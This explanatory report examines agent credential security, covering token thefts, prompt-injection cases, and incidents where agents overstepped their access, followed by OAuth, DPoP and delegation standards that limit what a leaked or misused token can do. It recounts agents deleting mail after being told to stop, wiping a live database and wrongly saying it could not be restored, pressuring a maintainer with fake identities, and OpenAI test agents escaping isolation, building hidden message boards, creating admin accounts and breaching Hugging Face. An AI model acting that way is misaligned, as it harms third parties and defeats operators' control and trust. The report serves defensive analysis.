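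From 8 to 18 August the intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. They searched the copied data for passwords, cloud keys and database tokens, so Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders mainly wanted more credentials. The intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature, which they used to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

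The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed log of what the intruder did in its Salesforce account:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The intruder logs in with the stolen credential and lists the kinds of data in the account |
| 13–14 | The intruder studies how Cloudflare organises its support cases and how much data Salesforce allows a program to request |
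| 16 | The intruder counts the support cases |
| 17 | The intruder copies the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the record of the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft tell Cloudflare about the breach |

Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send it secrets, but some had pasted them into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. Drift's access to support cases had therefore put other companies' Cloudflare accounts at risk, even though those companies may not have heard of Drift.

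Okta, which sells identity software, also used Drift, and the intruders tried a stolen token on its Salesforce account but failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* says the most important reason was that Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Okta benefits from telling this story, but the failed attempts in its logs matched the attack indicators Google had published.

Cancelling Drift's tokens ended that campaign. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that attackers began a similar one in late October using Gainsight, another business application that held customers' Salesforce tokens.

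### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, gave each agent an API key when its owner registered it. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the database where Moltbook stored those keys. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million agent keys, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. The agents belonged to 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each.

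Access came through a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser, according to Okta's *Agents run amok*. Supabase, Moltbook's database provider, intends this kind of key to be visible, but only if the site owner sets rules about which records it opens. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, attributes the exposure to those missing rules.

An outsider with an agent's key could post as that agent. Okta suggests that someone could have used a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud. Fortune (2026) reported that some private messages contained credentials for other services, so the damage could also have spread beyond Moltbook.

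Write access to the unprotected database was arguably more dangerous than read access. An outsider could have edited posts that thousands of agents were about to read, and some of those agents had access to their owners' email or files. The edited posts could therefore have led to misuse of credentials that Moltbook never held. According to AVID, Moltbook secured the database within hours of the report.

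### Why so few attacks are on record

The Hacker News (2025) reported in August 2025 that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the Drift theft might have affected. By early September, it reported that only 22 companies had publicly confirmed they were affected, about 3% of that number. More may have come forward later, and some of the 700 may have lost nothing, but most victims evidently saw little reason to announce it quickly.

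Many victims may not have known about the theft. Even Cloudflare, which has a large security team, learned of it from its suppliers six days after the intruder had finished. The intruder had logged in with a valid credential belonging to an approved application. Cloudflare acknowledges that companies struggle to log connections between different suppliers' software.

Misuse of an agent's access is even harder to detect. Salesloft could tell Drift's customers to look for connections from unfamiliar addresses, but that check wouldn't reveal a hijacked agent. Someone would have to notice that an ordinary-looking request made no sense, then trace it back to something the agent had read.

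Companies that disclose an attack may still leave out the most useful details. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account or why it kept customers' tokens in the environment they reached.

Researchers, by contrast, have strong reasons to publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. The number of demonstrations is therefore a poor measure of the number of attacks.

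The record of such attacks may also be thin because criminals have had easier options. One set of stolen Drift tokens worked against hundreds of companies without any prompt injection. That may be changing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August 2026 that criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for agents.

### Whether a different credential would have helped

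A narrower credential would have made the biggest difference in the GitHub demonstrations. If the token had covered only the public repository, the planted issue could still have hijacked the agent, but the agent would have had no private code to leak. Limiting the first agent's credentials to that agent would also have contained AgentCorruption. Narrower access would have contained Moltbook too, where the missing rules should have limited what the public key could access.

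How much access Drift needed depended on what each customer used it for. A chat agent that only collects visitors' contact details doesn't need permission to export years of support cases. If Cloudflare's connection had lacked that permission, the intruder couldn't have taken the 104 tokens this way. A company that wanted the agent to answer questions from past cases would have had to accept more of the risk.

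In Cline's case, the agent's own GitHub token already had narrow permissions, so restricting it further would have achieved little. Narrowing the publishing tokens would have helped. Khan recommended separate packages and publishers for nightly releases, so that a stolen nightly token couldn't be used to publish the version most people install.

A shorter-lived token would very probably have prevented the Cline release, because the intruder published on 17 February, about two weeks after the first signs of tampering. Cline has since replaced its permanent npm token with credentials that GitHub issues for each publishing job. A faster intruder could still act while the job is running. The intruder may not need to copy the credential, because a job that loads tampered files can publish the tampered result. The Codex demonstration targeted the next release, so limiting the publishing credential's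 lifetime or scope would not have been a dependable defence there.

Shorter lifetimes would have done less against the Drift theft. The intruders stole refresh tokens too, so short-lived access tokens wouldn't have locked them out. If the whole grant had expired after a day, they would have had to get another from Drift's systems, which they may have been able to do. They spent almost five days in Cloudflare's account, but once they knew what they wanted, copying the cases took only three minutes. A one-day limit would at least have forced them to hurry, which might have made them easier to notice.

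AgentCorruption used credentials that were already temporary. Lifetime was irrelevant in EchoLeak and the GitHub demonstrations, where the agents misused their own access.

Changing the credential would have helped least against EchoLeak. A company could have limited the loss by keeping Copilot away from its most sensitive files. But employees use Copilot to search their own mail and documents, and a credential narrow enough to make the attack harmless would have left it little to search. Okta's address restriction wouldn't have helped either, because Copilot was the rightful user of the access. Microsoft had to change how Copilot handled what it read and what it put in its answers.

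| Case | What the agent read | Credential and reach | What stopped it | Would a narrower one have helped? | Would a shorter-lived one have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration, 2025) | An outsider's email | The employee's access to mail, files and chats | Microsoft's patch | Only by limiting the loss | No |
| GitHub MCP (demonstration, 2025) | A public issue | The user's GitHub account, including private repositories | No single fix. Users can limit the repositories or check each action | Yes | No |
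| Salesloft Drift (real victims, 2025) | Nothing planted | OAuth tokens for customers' Salesforce records and some mailboxes | Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens. At Okta, address limits blocked them | Partly, depending on the customer's use | Partly |
| Moltbook (exposure, 2026) | Nothing planted | A public database key that opened 1.5 million agent keys | Moltbook secured the database | Yes | Hardly, while the database stayed open |
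| Cline (real victims, 2026) | Probably a public issue | A narrow GitHub token, then publishing tokens reached through a shared cache | Cline revoked the right token and published a clean version | Yes, for the publishing tokens | Yes, against this intruder |
| AgentCorruption (demonstration, 2026) | The researchers' prompt | Temporary AWS credentials that reached every agent in the account and region | Staged by researchers | Yes | No, they were already temporary |
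| Codex (demonstration, 2026) | A public issue | Secrets in the job's memory, then a route towards the published package | Staged by researchers | Not dependably | Not dependably |

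## Agents that overstep their access with no attacker involved

An agent can misuse its access even if nobody plants text for it to read. Suppose a customer of the refund shop deserves £40 back, but the payment company rejects the refund because the order is too old. The agent searches the shop's shared documents for a solution and finds a setup guide where a former employee wrote down an administrator's password. It logs in with the password, overrides the age limit and sends the money, although the shop never meant it to have administrator access.

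*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes a definition that covers this behaviour. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source, such as an attacker, told the agent to take it. A footnote classes actions that result from prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes attacks through planted text. The operator's policies can be implicit, so the shop needn't have written a rule against using other people's passwords.

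Three causes recur in the known cases. The agent loses or overrides an instruction to hold back, its credential allows more than the task needs, or it comes across a credential that nobody meant it to have.

### Instructions that the agent lost or ignored

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted much of her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context. OpenClaw then replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary, a common technique called compaction. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It kept deleting them after she told it to stop from her phone, so she had to run to the computer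 to stop it.

Yue's instruction existed only as text in the agent's context, which also had to hold thousands of emails. The agent's permission to delete mail was separate from the conversation, so compaction didn't affect it. Suggesting deletions requires only read access, so a token limited to Gmail's read-only scope would have been enough for the task and would have prevented the agent from deleting anything, even if it lost her instruction.

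Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, had a similar experience in July 2025. He was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it not to change anything without his permission. By his account, it then wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him he couldn't restore the data, but he could.

The agent mentioned the freeze when Lemkin questioned it, so it had probably not lost the instruction the way Yue's agent had. That is weak evidence, since a model's explanation of its own mistake may be wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Separating them is a better remedy than a firmer instruction because it works even if the agent ignores the user.

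### Access wider than the task

An ordinary login can give an agent more power than its owner realises. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) summarises a test in which Aikido Security recreated an incident at an Australian gym. An OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to book sessions on an imitation of the gym's website. The site showed members only the next seven days, but its server didn't enforce that limit or check who owned a booking before cancelling it.

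The agent booked beyond the seven days in 9 of 10 runs. In two runs it also cancelled another member's confirmed booking, and in one of these it expressed regret. These runs show that one member's login can in effect give access to everybody's bookings, and that an agent may discover this while trying to help its owner with something minor. Ten runs on a site built to contain these flaws can't show how often this happens on real websites.

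A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

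| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The count for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With only 43 runs, the model's true rate under these conditions could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. That range may be too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent, and some weren't. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

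In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent didn't need to steal a credential, because anyone can create an account online. Those accounts were non-human identities that no organisation had issued to the agent or listed in a register.

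None of the agents escaped AISI's test environment, and AISI hadn't told them to stay off outside websites. AISI says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task, though other agents overstepped with correct instructions.

In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, where an agent uses access it already has for something outside its task. He contrasts it with a containment failure, where an agent defeats security controls to get more access. The distinction is useful because a stronger sandbox helps only against containment failures. But he classifies the Hugging Face break-in purely as a containment failure, even though it began with agents misusing a credential that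 OpenAI had given them.

### Credentials found along the way

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and it briefed the White House because some involved US government websites.

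One case of this kind later became public. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), which relays reports by Axios and the Guardian, says Anthropic was using Claude to collect public data for an internal statistics project. The state of Georgia normally charges for a dashboard of vote counts, but an old version of its website issued access tokens to visitors. Claude requested one without being asked to and used it to get the data. According to Anthropic, Claude didn't access individual voter records or change any votes.

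The website issued the token itself, so the token would have passed a validity check. It is debatable whether a person who did the same would have done anything wrong. But Anthropic hadn't asked for paid data, and it has since added measures to block such actions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

All three causes contributed to the most serious case. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and went looking for the answers online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release.

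The problem began in May with a credential that granted too much access. OpenAI had given many agents the same login to an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed. The login also let them leave notes there, and agents that were supposed to work alone used the store as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, they didn't need to exploit any vulnerability to build it. In early July the company withdrew the shared login from new work, but within days agents had set up another board without it.

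The agents also used credentials that other people had left in public. In May, one agent used an exposed Hugging Face token to search for a file it needed for a training task unrelated to hacking. Later that month, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. On 10 July, an agent found 14 more tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could make changes on Hugging Face, and posted the tokens on the message board.

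The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach the company's internal credentials, an example of the chained reach described earlier. According to Dubach (2026), *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, several groups of servers and some code repositories. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* gives the same number of actions but a period of two and a half days. The agents therefore averaged roughly 150 to 300 actions an hour, depending on which period is right. The Decoder also reports that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms.

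Agents also created new credentials for themselves. When OpenAI cleaned up its systems, it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had made. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind. A service uses such a key to mark its tokens as genuine, so the model could make itself a new administrator credential. Cancelling the credentials that OpenAI had issued would therefore not have ended the agents' access.

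Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One said that using a leaked token was "potentially outside intended scope" but continued because the token might lead to the solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the agent that posted it was working on another task and had no power to authorise anything. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

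The "GO" message shows that uninstructed action and prompt injection can be hard to tell apart. The sender wasn't the operator and probably doesn't count as an adversarial source, so the action appears to be uninstructed under the US definition. But the agent treated text from an unauthorised source as a command, which is the same mistake an agent makes when it obeys a stranger's email. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help in both situations.

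OpenAI thinks very hard tasks were one of the main causes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. Hugging Face had to replace its credentials whatever the agents intended.

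### How often this happens in ordinary use

The most serious cases come from tests of hacking ability, so they are a poor guide to everyday risk. The testers told the agents to attack something, turned off safeguards and sometimes set tasks that may have been impossible. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were affecting real people. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* also warns against concluding that the public versions of Claude are attacking systems on their own.

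OpenAI has some direct evidence that the test conditions mattered. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the effect is so large that even a substantial error would leave ordinary use much safer than the tests.

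Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the largest search for such behaviour. It covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In each, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

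Four incidents in 481 million transcripts understates the risk for agents with outside access, because many of those transcripts came from settings where the agent had no way to reach an outside system. Anthropic's earlier search is more informative. It covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and it found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have a serious incident about every seven weeks. Most companies don't ask their agents to hack anything, so their rate is probably much lower. However, the earlier search missed the fourth incident, so the one in 47,000 figure may itself be too low.

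Anthropic considers the misbehaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That conclusion is reasonable for break-ins but less convincing for smaller oversteps, because the Georgia case arose in a statistics project, and Yue and Lemkin were doing everyday work. Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation doesn't fully explain the severe cases. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked.

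User reports don't establish how often agents overstep their access. Claw Times describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which collected nearly 700 cases of agents scheming or disobeying from posts on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and found a fivefold increase over that period. But far more people were using agents by the end of it, and people who lose their files are more likely to post than people whose agents caused no problems. To calculate a rate, the researchers would also need to know how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

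The evidence therefore suggests that an agent in ordinary use is very unlikely to break into another company. It is considerably more likely to delete something it shouldn't or use a password it happened to find, and the damage then depends mostly on what its access allows.

### Limits on access and filters for malicious text

A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in most of these cases. Yue's emails were ordinary, and Georgia's website issued its token without any deception. A filter might have caught the "GO" message between agents, but the agents already had the leaked credentials. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions could still lose its user's instruction or use a password it came across.

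Limits on access work better because they apply regardless of why an agent makes a mistake. The table compares the access each agent needed with the access it had.

| Case | What the task needed | What the agent could also use | Limit that would probably have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw inbox | Reading mail | Permission to delete it | A read-only scope |
| Replit | A development database | The live database | Separate credentials for each |
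| Gym test | One member's bookings | Every member's bookings | An ownership check by the gym's server |
| AISI | Certain downloads | The whole internet | A list of approved sites |
| Georgia | Free public data | A token that the site gave to visitors | A list of approved sites, or a repair by the state |
| Hugging Face | Software packages | A shared login, then other people's credentials | Read-only package access, tighter network limits and cancellation of exposed tokens |

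NIST, NSA and CISA recommend most of these limits. They advise organisations to give agents only the access they need and, where possible, to let them connect only to approved destinations. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently. Employees might overlook a forgotten password in the shop's old setup guide for years, but an agent stuck on a refund may find it by searching every document it can open. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic has since reduced standing access to systems that hold model weights and customer data, and that it blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

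It is still worth telling agents the scope of the task and any restrictions, as the same guidance recommends. Doing so takes almost no effort, and part of the hundredfold improvement that OpenAI measured may have come from ChatGPT's standing instructions. But a company shouldn't rely on an instruction alone to prevent an outcome it couldn't accept.

Restricting an agent's own credentials does little to stop it from using somebody else's. Even if OpenAI had given its agents read-only access to software packages, the 14 exposed tokens would still have worked for any agent that reached the internet. Only the tokens' owners or Hugging Face could have cancelled them beforehand. GitGuardian found that most of the leaked secrets it retested still worked years later, which suggests there are many other working credentials online for agents to find.

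## Limiting what a credential allows and who can use it

Cancelling exposed tokens deals with leaks that have already happened. A company can also make a leaked token nearly useless by issuing tokens that each work for only one task, in one program, for a few minutes. The main standards for doing this date from 2023 or earlier.

### One refund through a well-built system

Suppose the refund shop adds three components. An identity issuer gives each running program a certificate, a login server issues tokens, and a refund gateway sits between the agent and the payment company. When the customer with the broken kettle asks for a refund on order 4417, the request goes through four steps:

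1. **Identifying the process.** The issuer inspects the running agent and gives it a short-lived certificate.
2. **Exchanging the grant.** The agent sends the login server proof of its own identity and the support manager's token, and asks for permission to refund order 4417. The server replies with a new, much narrower token.
3. **Calling the gateway.** The agent sends the new token with the refund request, along with a signature made with its private key.
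4. **Paying.** The gateway checks the token and the signature, then calls the payment company with the shop's API key.

The certificate in step 1 follows SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for identifying running programs. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the issuer can check which user account the program runs under, the fingerprint of its container image and the details of its cloud machine. A rogue program on the same server therefore can't get the refund agent's certificate just by asking for it. This check works only if the shop controls the machines. South points out that an outside company can't see the environment the issuer inspected, so SPIFFE doesn't extend easily beyond one organisation.

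Step 2 uses OAuth token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, one of the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards. Without an exchange, the agent might present the manager's own token everywhere, and the services couldn't tell that the agent was acting for the manager. With an exchange, the login server can grant only the permissions that the refund needs, that the manager has, and that the shop allows the agent to use. The standard lets the server narrow the token but doesn't require it to, so the protection depends on the shop's policy.

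The new token is a short signed record with these fields:

| Field | In this example | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's login server, whose signature covers the whole token | Forged or altered tokens |
| User (`sub`) | The support manager | Actions beyond the manager's own permissions |
| Agent (`act`) | The refund agent | Agent requests that pass for the manager's own |
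| Target (`aud`) | The refund gateway | Use at the mail provider or any other service |
| Action (`authorization_details`) | Refund order 4417, up to £40 | Other orders, larger sums and other payments |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Five minutes after issue | Use by anyone who finds the token later |
| Key (`cnf`) | A fingerprint of the agent's public key | Use by anyone without the matching private key |

These fields protect the shop only if the gateway checks them. If it verified the signature but ignored the target, it would accept a token that the login server had issued for the mailbox.

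The key field relies on DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession, RFC 9449). The agent generates a public and a private key, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the request's type and address, the time and a one-off ID. The gateway checks the signature against the fingerprint. Somebody who copies the token from a log file can't produce that signature.

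Binding a token to a private key can stop a thief who acts before the token expires. The intruder in the Drift theft copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, so a five-minute token would have lasted long enough. A key-bound token would have been useless without the private key, although an intruder with that much access to Drift's systems might have found the key too.

DPoP's signature doesn't cover the contents of the request, so it can't tie the request to a particular amount or recipient. If planted text hijacks the agent, the agent will sign the fraudulent request with the right key.

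### A token that caps the payment

An ordinary OAuth scope is a label such as "refunds", with no standard place for an amount. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR, RFC 9396) let a program ask for permission in a structured form instead. For the kettle, the permission might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "shop_refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-4417",
  "maximum": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "40.00"}
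}
```

RFC 9396 requires the `type` field and defines a few common fields, including `actions` and `identifier`. The shop invented `maximum` for its own use, and its gateway needs code to enforce that limit. A company can cap payments this way only at a service whose developers have added support.

The login server should set the amount from the price in the order record, which a customer's email can't change. If the server copied the amount from the agent's request, a hijacked agent could ask for £4,000.

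A cap can still fail if two requests arrive together. Suppose the gateway receives two £40 refunds for order 4417 at the same instant. Each check finds no earlier refund, so both requests pass and the shop pays £80. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, describes this weakness in payment limits generally. In its design, the system reserves the money before it issues a credential, so that money is no longer available to a second request.

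Their credential also works only once and is tied to a digest, a fingerprint computed from the payer, recipient, amount and other details. If any of these change, the digest changes and the payment fails. An agent therefore couldn't show the manager one refund and send another. But the digest doesn't help if the agent proposes the wrong refund and the manager approves it.

The agent may need the manager's fresh permission for larger refunds while she is away from her desk. Under a standard called CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), the agent sends a request to the login server, which prompts her on her phone and issues a token if she approves. South considers this well suited to agents that work long after their user has left. Otsuka and colleagues argue that it can't keep up with the speed of autonomous agents. It could work for a few large refunds a week, but not for every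 call an agent makes.

### A broker that keeps the secret

The refund gateway is a credential broker, a kind of vault that makes the call itself and never gives the agent the key. The payment company, like many services, accepts only an API key, so the gateway takes the agent's detailed token and sends the company the API key instead. South recommends this kind of translation for services that can't yet recognise agents.

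Otsuka and colleagues also describe another version, in which the broker gives the agent a short-lived token for one call. An attacker could still steal the token, but it would soon expire.

An agent used to need one secret to get the others from a broker. Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's Vault, a product for storing secrets, now accepts a SPIFFE identity in place of that first secret.

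A broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse, because the agent can still request a refund that the shop doesn't owe. The gateway can apply rules to each request, but keeping the key secret doesn't help it distinguish a fraudulent refund from a legitimate one.

Some services also return secrets in their ordinary data. A broker for the support manager's mailbox would hide her OAuth token from the model, but it would still have to deliver her messages, including any password-reset links.

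Brokers also concentrate risk. Anyone who takes over a broker can use every key it holds, so it needs much stronger protection than the agent. The Drift theft affected so many companies because Salesloft held tokens for all of them.

### Handing work to another agent

Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to check the customer's photograph of the broken kettle. Each handover should reduce the permissions or leave them the same, a rule that identity specialists call scope attenuation. If P₀ is the set of things the manager may do, P₁ the refund agent's set and P₂ the photo checker's set, the rule is

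P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

| Holder | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Support manager (P₀) | Read every order, and refund up to £1,000 a day |
| Refund agent (P₁) | Read order 4417, and refund it up to £40 |
| Photo checker (P₂) | Read order 4417 |

If the photo checker asks to read order 4418, the system should refuse, because the refund agent can't read that order either.

The subset rule doesn't limit the total across several helpers. The refund agent could give two helpers permission to refund order 4417 up to £40 each. Both grants would obey the rule, yet together the helpers could refund £80. The gateway would need a shared total of what it had already paid, as it would for simultaneous requests.

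South describes two ways to narrow a token at each handover. In token exchange, the agent asks the login server for a more restricted token. This keeps policy in one place and makes revocation easier, but each exchange takes time. The other way is to use formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

Macaroons do this with a keyed hash *H*, a function that turns a secret and some text into a fingerprint. The issuer computes *s*₀ from its secret key and the token's ID. To add the restriction *c*₁, such as "order 4417 only", the holder computes

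*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, *c*₁)

and passes on *s*₁ but not *s*₀. The next agent can add a restriction of its own in the same way. It can't remove *c*₁, because nobody can feasibly work backwards from *s*₁ to *s*₀. The issuer knows the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and check it.

A single handover from a user to an agent works well today because one login server usually has records of the user, the agent and the service, so it can certify the identities of all three in one token. South finds existing OAuth methods adequate for agents that stay within one organisation and work while their user is present.

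The subset rule is harder to enforce in longer delegation chains. RFC 8693 lets a token list earlier agents by nesting one `act` field inside another, but it requires services to consider only the current agent when deciding access. The list can help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't enforce the rule.

Otsuka and colleagues write that there is no widely deployed token format that proves each handover and no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company calls a permission "refunds.write" and another calls one "payments.manage", a program can't tell from the names whether the first is a subset of the second.

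A large company can solve much of this internally. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* reports that Uber built a system that exchanges tokens at every handover and records the chain from the person to the tool. Okta adds that most companies will never have the engineers to build one. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells a product for the same job, but it is probably right about small firms like the refund shop.

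### The standards in late 2026

Several groups are trying to standardise the missing parts. The table shows how far they had got.

| Work | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, RAR and DPoP | Narrower, more detailed and key-bound tokens | Published IETF standards |
| Transaction tokens | A record of the user, the program and the permission, passed along a chain of calls | Draft with working-group agreement, not yet a standard |
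| Transaction tokens for agents | Use of those tokens by AI agents | One author's proposal |
| Identity Assertion grant | A way for a company's login service to vouch for its users to another application | Emerging |
| Agent identity draft | How to combine existing standards for agents | Early draft in an IETF working group |
| MCP authorisation | An agent's login to a tool server | In use, with gaps beyond that server |

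Transaction tokens are the closest to completion. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) designed them in *Transaction Tokens* to keep the original user and permission attached to a request as it passes from program to program. The eleventh revision appeared on 30 July 2026, and the working group planned to send it to the IETF's steering group in December. The tokens work within one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems, so they don't cover handovers between companies.

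*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (IETF, 2026), an April 2026 proposal, added separate fields for the acting agent and the person or system that started it. The May version (Raut, 2026) defines no new kind of token and works within the existing design.

The Identity Assertion grant lets an agent in one application get a token for another. The user logs in through her employer's login service, which then confirms her identity to the second application. The employer can therefore control the connection centrally. Fisher and Galluzzo, writing for NIST in August 2026, still listed the grant among emerging standards.

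The agent identity draft is broader and at an earlier stage. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) first posted it in March as their own submission, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. In April, Otsuka and colleagues noted that its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". The version that the IETF (2026) published in July applies and extends existing standards "rather than defining new protocols". By September, the IETF working group on workload identity (WIMSE) had adopted the draft under a new name. Adoption means that the group will work on the text, not that it has approved it.

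MCP's authorisation rules, which are already in use, build on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth. The June 2025 revision required the agent's software to state which server a token is for, and barred that server from passing the token on to another service. A token for the shop's MCP server therefore shouldn't work at the payment company. The server needs a separate credential for the payment company, and South found that MCP had not fully standardised how it should get one.

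The same revision also made authorisation optional, leaving the decision to whoever runs the server. This helps explain why about 40% of live servers in the study described earlier exposed their tools without authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues add that an agent that logs in to an MCP server implicitly gains access to every tool there. A tool call also carries no verifiable link to the approval that justified it.

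### Recording who acted

Under impersonation, the shop's log would show "support manager refunded £40". With delegation, the token has separate fields for the user and the agent, so the log would show "refund agent, acting for support manager, refunded £40". An investigator could then find every refund the agent made without questioning the manager about each one.

The name "refund agent" may not be precise enough if the shop runs hundreds of copies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting discussed whether an OAuth identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance. The software's identity may be enough for the gateway to allow or refuse a refund, but an investigator needs to identify the instance, because only that copy read the fraudulent email.

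Better records can also expose users. In Flanagan's example, a woman's agent books a flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is keeping from her employer. If every service received the same identifiers for her and her agent, the services could combine their records and learn far more than any one of them needed. The shop could reduce this risk by keeping the manager's name in its own log and sending each outside company a different pseudonym for her. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that any current framework fully reconciles investigators' need to link events with the need to keep those events separate for privacy.

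Every agent also needs a named owner who can explain what it is for and switch it off. A register should list each agent's owner and credentials. Cline's staff deleted the wrong publishing token, and a register that matched each token to its job might have prevented that. Someone else has to take over an agent when its owner leaves the organization, so South advises against tying an agent's management to one person's workflow.

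### Withdrawing access

A login server can stop issuing new tokens at once, but tokens it has already issued may keep working until they expire. Suppose an agent has a token for refunds in general and starts sending £40 every two seconds. The shop's loss after the owner revokes access is

loss = refunds per second × delay in seconds × £40

| What ends the access | Further refunds | Further loss |
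|---|---|---|
| The token expires an hour later | 1,800 | £72,000 |
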